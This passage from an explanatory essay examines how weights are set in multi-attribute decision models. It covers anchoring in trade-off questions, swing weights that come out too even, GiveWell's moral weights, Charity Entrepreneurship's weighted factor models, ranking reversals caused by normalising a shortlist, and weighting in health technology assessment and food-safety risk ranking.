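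*On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) also recommends letting people examine and revise their weights as they go. One of the thesis's experiments showed that learning more about the method could reduce the biases that appear when an analyst rearranges or splits the attributes. Pöyhönen knew of no reports on whether weighting biases occur in real decisions.

### Trade-off weights depend on the reference attribute

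Trade-off questions help people notice the range, but they are hard to answer consistently. In a 1991 experiment reported in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, 200 people weighted attributes of nuclear waste sites. Trade-off weights were the least consistent of the four kinds tested. Swing weights were quite consistent but didn't closely match the weights of managers at the US Department of Energy. Weights from putting a price on each change matched the managers' weights best, though the managers' values weren't necessarily right for everyone else.

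Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, found another problem. They asked 336 people in six European countries about apartments that differed in rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops. One set of questions used the most important attribute, usually rent, as the reference, and people said how much it would have to improve to match a full swing on each of the others. The other set used the least important attribute as the reference, and people said how much each of the others would have to improve to match a full swing on that attribute. Both sets should give the same weights.

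| Attribute | Most important as reference | Least important as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.553 |
| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 |
| Least important | 0.135 | 0.116 |

One participant's answers about rent implied that the full swing in distance to the shops was worth 0.6 times the full swing in commuting distance. When asked to compare the two distances directly, the same participant gave an answer that implied 0.5.

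Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting point. People understate how much a shorter commute is worth if they start from the highest rent and don't lower it far enough, and overstate it if they start from the longest commute and don't shorten it far enough.

These differences can change decisions. When Sun and colleagues used both sets of weights to rank five simulated apartments, the average correlation between the rankings (Kendall's tau) was 0.69. This means the two rankings differed, on average, in how they ordered about 1.5 of the ten pairs of apartments.

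Their remedy is to ask both sets of questions and calculate the weights that best fit all the answers. This gave the most important attribute a weight of 0.581 and the middle one 0.299. Both figures lie between the earlier ones, as expected of a compromise, so they don't show that the combined weights are closer to what people value. The experiment also never varied the ranges, so it can't show whether the combined method makes people more sensitive to them.

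### Swing weights may be too even

Two health studies compared swing weights with a discrete choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between complete options and researchers infer the weights from their choices. In one of them, *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023) asked 459 Dutch adults with diabetes about glucose monitors that differed on seven attributes. Cost was the most important attribute under both methods. But the highest average weight was 1.4 times the lowest with swing weighting and 14.9 times the lowest in the choice experiment.

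In the swing task, people gave 100 points to the most valuable improvement and rated the others from 0 to 100. More than 55 percent gave at least two attributes the same points. Disagreement between people also made the averages more even. When Whichello and colleagues calculated weights from people's rankings alone, the formula gave each person's top attribute about 18 times the weight of the bottom one, yet the highest average weight was only 1.5 times the lowest. The 14.9-fold figure comes from average effects on choice rather than averages of each person's weights, so the gap between 1.4 and 14.9 exaggerates how differently individuals answered.

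*Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance* (Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by calculating weights for each person under both methods before averaging. The study covered 307 lung cancer patients in Italy and Belgium. The chance of surviving five years, which ranged from 10 to 40 percent, received the most weight under both methods, but it received 59 to 63 percent in the choice experiment and only 31 to 33 percent with swing weighting.

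The difference matters for treatment decisions. If value is linear, the Italian patients' choices imply that they would accept an increase of about 6.6 percentage points in the risk of extreme tiredness to gain one percentage point of survival, while their swing weights imply that they would accept an increase of only 2.9 points.

Veldwijk and colleagues suggest that people tend to spread points too evenly when rating one attribute highly doesn't leave fewer points for the others. In a follow-up with 14 patients, dividing a fixed 100 points among the attributes gave weights closer to those from the choice experiment. However, the sample was very small, and earlier research had found this method less reliable.

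Neither study varied the ranges, so neither can show how well swing weights adjust to them. Suppose the true ratio of two weights is 4 to 1 and a person reports 2 to 1. If one range doubles and the true ratio becomes 8 to 1, the person may report 4 to 1, which is still too low but fully reflects the change in range. But a person who always reports the square root of the true ratio would say about 2.8 to 1, and the adjustment would be much too small.

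The choice experiments may also have made the weights too uneven. Baron notes that people who rate options with many attributes tend to concentrate on the few they care about most, and the same could happen when they choose. Asking for a choice also doesn't guarantee that people will pay attention to quantity. In a 1994 survey that Baron describes, people who named their own price would pay 57 percent more to preserve 57 wilderness areas than to preserve one, compared with 34 percent more among those who only accepted or refused a stated price.

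## Weighting criteria in health spending, charity evaluation and cause comparisons

A funder choosing between preventing deaths and raising incomes can give each goal a percentage weight or put a value on each death prevented and on a given increase in income. Only the percentage weights have to change when the range of results across the options changes.

### Values per unit

GiveWell, which looks for programmes that save and improve the most lives per dollar, assigns a value to each unit of an outcome and calls these values moral weights. Doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1. GiveWell (2025) currently counts preventing a newborn's death as 84, a five-year-old's as 134 and a forty-year-old's as 86. Preventing the loss of one healthy year to disability counts as 2.3.

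GiveWell multiplies each of these values by how much of that outcome a programme achieves, then adds up the results. In one of its simplified examples, a malaria programme prevents 100 deaths at an average age of one. Each death prevented counts as 127 units, for a total of 12,700. In another, a programme cures 100 children of clubfoot for 50 years. Each year with clubfoot in both feet counts as a loss of 0.237 healthy years, so the programme produces 100 × 50 × 0.237 × 2.3, or about 2,725 units.

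GiveWell doesn't present its method in terms of percentage weights, but weights that would give the same ranking can be calculated. If value is linear, the weight of an outcome is proportional to its value per unit times its range. Suppose the programmes on a list prevent between 0 and 100 deaths at age one and provide between 0 and 12,700 doublings of consumption. The two ranges are worth the same, so each outcome gets 50 percent. If the programmes that prevent more than 10 deaths are removed from the list, the weight of deaths should fall to 9 percent. GiveWell's method makes this correction automatically, but a funder who had fixed the weights at 50 percent each would have to recalculate them.

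Some percentage weights don't depend on ranges. GiveWell (2020) set values for deaths at different ages by giving 60 percent of the weight to a survey of donors, 30 percent to years of life lost and 10 percent to one staff member's earlier values. These percentages are used to average three estimates of the same quantity, so they don't measure how much one attribute is worth relative to another.

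### Getting the values right

Evaluators still need values per unit, and people who neglect quantity can't supply them reliably. In 2019, GiveWell paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. Partly because of the results, GiveWell raised the value of preventing a child's death from 48 to 100. But IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes a serious problem with the answers. A substantial share of respondents chose to save one more life however many people would otherwise receive cash.

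No finite value per life fits those answers. Some respondents may have considered life too sacred to trade for money, which is a moral view rather than a failure to notice the numbers. GiveWell also suspected that respondents wanted to give socially acceptable answers, and didn't trust the survey to measure their preferences accurately. It commissioned new studies from IDinsight in 2025, noting in *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* that it had last revisited its moral weights in 2020. The current values still come from what it calls an unsatisfactory mix of ad hoc projects and practical adjustments.

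People can also be insensitive to differences between smaller quantities. The 1995 car safety study by Michael Jones-Lee, Graham Loomes and Peter Philips, mentioned earlier, used risk reductions of 4 and 12 in 100,000. If value is proportional to the reduction, paying only 20 percent more for the larger one corresponds to an RSI of (1.2 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 0.1, about the same as for direct importance weights in Fischer's experiments.

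Baron shows how this changes the value per unit of risk. If people pay $100 for the smaller reduction and $120 for the larger one, each unit is worth $25 in the first case and $10 in the second. If the pattern holds for a reduction of 0.44 in 100,000, they would pay about $69, or $156 per unit. A government could therefore get almost any value for safety by choosing the size of the reduction in its survey. Multiplying that value by the amount of risk a new road scheme prevents wouldn't correct the error.

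Researchers often ask people to rate how bad a health condition is on a scale from normal health to death, and these ratings have a similar weakness. Peter Ubel and colleagues found in 1996 that people don't adjust their ratings enough when the condition used for comparison changes. A mild condition therefore looks too serious when people compare it with death. A cost-effectiveness model that used such ratings would overvalue treatments for mild conditions relative to saving lives.

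People can also let irrelevant quantities affect how much they value a unit of benefit. In another study that Baron describes, people were less willing to pay for government medical insurance for a disease when more patients couldn't be cured, even though the number who could be was the same. Apparently, the number of cures seemed small next to the number of patients. A funder that divides the number of people helped by the size of the problem would build the same mistake into its method.

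### Percentage weights on preset scales

Charity Entrepreneurship, which researches ideas for new charities and helps people start them, has used percentage-style weights alongside cost-effectiveness estimates. *Weighted Factor Model* describes part of the organization's 2019/2020 research process. Researchers scored each idea on preset questions about its strength, limiting factors, difficulty of carrying it out and side effects, then combined the scores using preset weights. The combined score generally got between a quarter and a half of the weight in the final judgment, and three other methods got the rest.

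Charity Entrepreneurship recognised that the spread of scores on a criterion affects how much that criterion counts. If a researcher's scores for scale vary a lot but nearly every idea gets a four or five for tractability, scale will have more influence on the ranking, even if the researcher considers tractability more important. To correct for this, the organisation proposed converting the scores to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations an option lies above or below the average.

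Whether z-scores help depends on why the scores vary. If the researcher used a wider range of scores for one criterion than for the other, z-scores correct for that. But if the ideas really differ more in scale than in tractability, scale should have more influence, just as price should when washing machines cost between $300 and $1,500. Z-scores remove that extra influence unless the weights change too. Charity Entrepreneurship's explanation of z-scores doesn't tie the weights to what a standard deviation, or a move from worst to best, is worth. It also doesn't mention the range sensitivity principle, so applying the principle here is an inference.

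Charity Entrepreneurship has since become Ambitious Impact, and its methods may have changed. Fairless, Murar and Cox (2026), in *Growth Research, a Methods Site, and SADs 2.0 (AIM Research Update)*, announced a public site with the organisation's current guidance on prioritisation and cost-effectiveness. Ambitious Impact's training materials also include a chapter on weighted factor models.

### How a shortlist can reverse a ranking

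An invented example shows how much harm normalising can do. Projects on a long list are scored on health gain, which ranges from 0 to 100 units and has a weight of 60 percent, and on evidence, which ranges from 0 to 10 and has a weight of 40 percent. Projects A and B reach the shortlist. A would produce 50 units of health gain and scores 5 for evidence, while B would produce 45 units and scores 8.

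On the original scales, B wins 59 to 50. If the funder rescales both criteria so that the worst project on the shortlist scores 0 and the best scores 100, A gets 100 for health and 0 for evidence, and B gets the opposite. With the old weights, A now wins 60 to 40.

The reweighting formula gives the correct weights by multiplying each old weight by the share of the original scale that the shortlist covers. That share is 5 percent for health and 30 percent for evidence, which gives 0.03 and 0.12. Scaled to sum to 100 percent, the new weights are 20 percent for health and 80 percent for evidence, and B wins by 80 to 20.

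Adding a third project, C, with a health gain of 80 and no evidence, changes the result again. The last two columns use the old weights.

| Project | Original scales | Rescaled to A and B | Rescaled to A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | 33.6 |
| B | 59 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 48 | not listed | 60 |

C is the worst of the three on the original scales, but it comes first after rescaling. Adding C also puts B back ahead of A, although neither has changed. Z-scores with the old weights produce the same two reversals.

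Z-scores can also give the right answer if the funder corrects the weights. On the original scales, a unit of health adds 0.6 points to the total and a unit of evidence adds 4. Across A and B, the standard deviation is 2.5 for health and 1.5 for evidence. Multiplying each criterion's value per unit by its standard deviation gives weights of 1.5 for health and 6 for evidence, or 20 and 80 percent again. These weights produce the same ranking as the original scales, so the funder did not need to normalise the shortlist.

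Guides to weighted factor models recommend normalising so that the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of units. If one criterion is the number of people helped and another is a score out of 10, the number of people helped will determine the ranking when the raw figures are added, and counting people in thousands would change the result. A scale with fixed ends also solves this problem, provided the weights refer to those ends. *Some things you might want to do*, a post about improving weighted factor models, lists when and how not to normalise among the topics that users of these models often neglect.

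### Scale, neglectedness and solvability

People choosing which cause to work on, such as malaria or factory farming, often compare the causes' scale, neglectedness and solvability. *Some things you might want to do* describes this framework as a kind of weighted factor model itself, and names the careers organisation 80,000 Hours among the users of such models. Unlike health gains and income gains, these factors can be defined so that they multiply:

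good done per extra dollar = scale × solvability × neglectedness

Here scale is the good done by solving one percent of the problem. Solvability is the percentage of the problem that a one percent increase in resources would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases resources. When the three are multiplied, the percentages cancel out, leaving good done per dollar.

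Adding scores gives the same ranking as multiplying the underlying factors if a point stands for the same multiple on every factor and all points count equally. Suppose one point means a tenfold difference. If one cause scores two points higher than another for scale and one point lower for solvability, it is 100 times better on scale and 10 times worse on solvability, so an extra dollar does 10 times as much good.

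Rescaling each factor to 0–10 usually breaks this rule. Consider causes whose scale varies a millionfold, neglectedness a thousandfold and solvability tenfold. A millionfold range contains six tenfold steps, so after rescaling, a tenfold difference in scale is worth 1.7 points, while a tenfold difference in solvability is worth 10. If cause X has 100 times the scale of cause Y, Y is 10 times as solvable, and both are equally neglected, X should rank higher. But with a weight of one third on each factor, X gains only 1.1 points from its scale, while Y gains 3.3 from its solvability.

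To correct this, the weights have to be proportional to the number of tenfold steps in each criterion's range, which makes them 60, 30 and 10 percent. X then gains 2 points and Y gains 1. This is the range sensitivity principle applied to logarithms, with the range measured in tenfold steps instead of dollars or people. Nobody has to decide whether scale is "more important" than solvability, because the multiplication determines how they trade off.

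### Multiplying instead of adding

Many weighted factor models use scores that aren't logarithmic. Some users recommend combining them with a weighted geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

The argument against adding weighted scores is that high scores on other criteria can make up for a fatal weakness. Suppose a charity is choosing where to treat a disease and gives 30 percent of the weight to how common the disease is. A country that has no cases but gets 10 out of 10 on everything else scores 7, while a country that gets 6 on everything scores 6. The geometric mean gives the first country 0 and the second 6.

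A geometric mean also avoids one problem with ranges. Doubling all the scores on a criterion multiplies every option's total by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same without any change in the weights. This works only if a score of zero means that the quantity is absent. If the worst project on the shortlist scores 0 on each criterion, A and B each have a zero on some criterion and both totals are 0. The scores must also be proportional to the quantities. If each point stands for a tenfold difference, the points should be added rather than multiplied.

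In a geometric mean, giving scale a weight of 20 percent and solvability 10 percent makes a tenfold difference in scale count as much as a hundredfold difference in solvability. If the two factors multiply to give the good done, they should have the same weight.

Critics raise a deeper objection to adding, which is that it requires a meaningless exchange rate between units such as years of healthy life and percentage points of a project's chance of success. A weight can set an exchange rate between two separate benefits, as GiveWell's values do for doublings of consumption and deaths prevented. But a chance of success has no fixed exchange rate with anything. Raising it by 10 percentage points adds 10 units of expected benefit if success would bring 100 units, and only 1 unit if success would bring 10. How much money the higher chance is worth therefore depends on the size of the benefit.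 This violates preferential independence, so no correction for the range can repair the model. The same doubt applies to the evidence score in the shortlist example if weak evidence means that the health gain may not be real.

The solution is to multiply the factors that produce a single effect and add the separate effects. A drawback is that an error in one factor carries through to the total. If a researcher overstates the number of people affected a hundredfold, the estimated benefit is also a hundred times too large. Weighted factor models cap the influence of each factor, which Charity Entrepreneurship called "sandboxing" and considered an advantage. But the cap also applies when the number is correct and one project really does help a hundred times as many people.

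### Deciding which drugs to pay for

Health technology assessment is the process of deciding which treatments a health system should pay for. Some agencies and researchers use weighted criteria for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases. These drugs are often expensive, and their benefits are hard to measure because the trials have so few patients. Baran-Kooiker, Czech and Kooiker (2018), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs*, reviewed 29 publications on the subject. The two most common ways of setting weights were to rate each criterion on a five-point scale, or to divide points among groups of criteria and then among the criteria in each group. Neither method requires anyone to compare a change from worst to best on one criterion with such a change on another.

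This makes disagreements hard to interpret. In a Ukrainian workshop, one group gave a drug's therapeutic effect a weight of 5 out of 100, and another gave it 60. The groups may have had very different values, or they may have had the same values but imagined different gaps between the least and most effective drugs.

A Bulgarian project set a threshold of 70 points out of 100 for recommending a drug and 50 for paying for it under certain conditions. Thresholds like these make sense only on scales with fixed ends. In the shortlist example, rescaling changed project A's score from 50 points to 60 and then to 33.6, although the project itself had not changed.

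Baran-Kooiker and colleagues report that Fedyaeva and colleagues compared direct and swing weights in Russia by interviewing 25 healthcare decision-makers twice, a week apart, about ten criteria for orphan drugs. The decision-makers rated each criterion separately on a 10-point scale in the direct method, and took into account how much drugs could differ on each criterion in swing weighting.

| | Direct rating | Swing weighting |
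|---|---|---|
| Most important | Availability of treatment | Effect on life expectancy |
| Least important | Burden on caregivers | Likelihood of side effects |

The swing weights also differed more from one another than the direct weights did. In the study of glucose monitors, swing weights were much more even than the weights from choices, so direct weights may be more even still. But the Russian researchers didn't vary the ranges, and they had no independent measure of what the decision-makers valued. Their study therefore shows that the weights depend on how the question is asked, but it doesn't show that the swing weights were right.

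Swing questions also need clear end points. Chan, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Determining essential priorities for future investigation*, plan to rank 25 research topics in cancer treatment by urgency, feasibility and affordability. Participants imagine a topic that is worst on all three criteria and choose which one they would most like to raise to its best level. This is the right question, but the levels run from "very low" to "very high". One participant may imagine that the least affordable study costs ten times as much as the most affordable, while another may imagine that it costs twice as much. Their weights for affordability would then refer to different ranges.

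*A framework for the recursive risk-ranking of foodborne zoonotic threats* (Al Dahouk and Montibeller, 2026) describes the ranges more fully. It applies the same kind of model to food safety rather than drugs. Seven experts at the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment weighted four kinds of harm from germs in food. For public health, the scale ran from no impact to a long or widespread outbreak of a lethal disease. The experts set their swing weights without considering particular germs, so that nobody could favour one.

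Public health received 41.7 percent of the weight, economic harm 25 percent, social harm 20.8 percent and consumer perception 12.5 percent. Al Dahouk and Montibeller explain the high weight of public health partly by its wide range, and name insensitivity to range as the bias they wanted to reduce. Because the ends of the scales are fixed, the weights can stay the same when a new germ is added to the list.

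The institute would have to change the weights if it narrowed a scale. The experts' median score for a serious but non-lethal disease with a localised outbreak was 80 out of 100. If that became the worst level on the public health scale, the formula would lower the weight of public health from 41.7 to 36.4 percent.

The project is also right to add the four kinds of harm to get a germ's overall impact, then multiply this by the estimated probabilities of finding the germ in a particular food. It doesn't establish how well the experts adjusted their weights to the ranges, because they weighted only one set of ranges. In Fischer's experiments, swing weights changed too little when the ranges changed.
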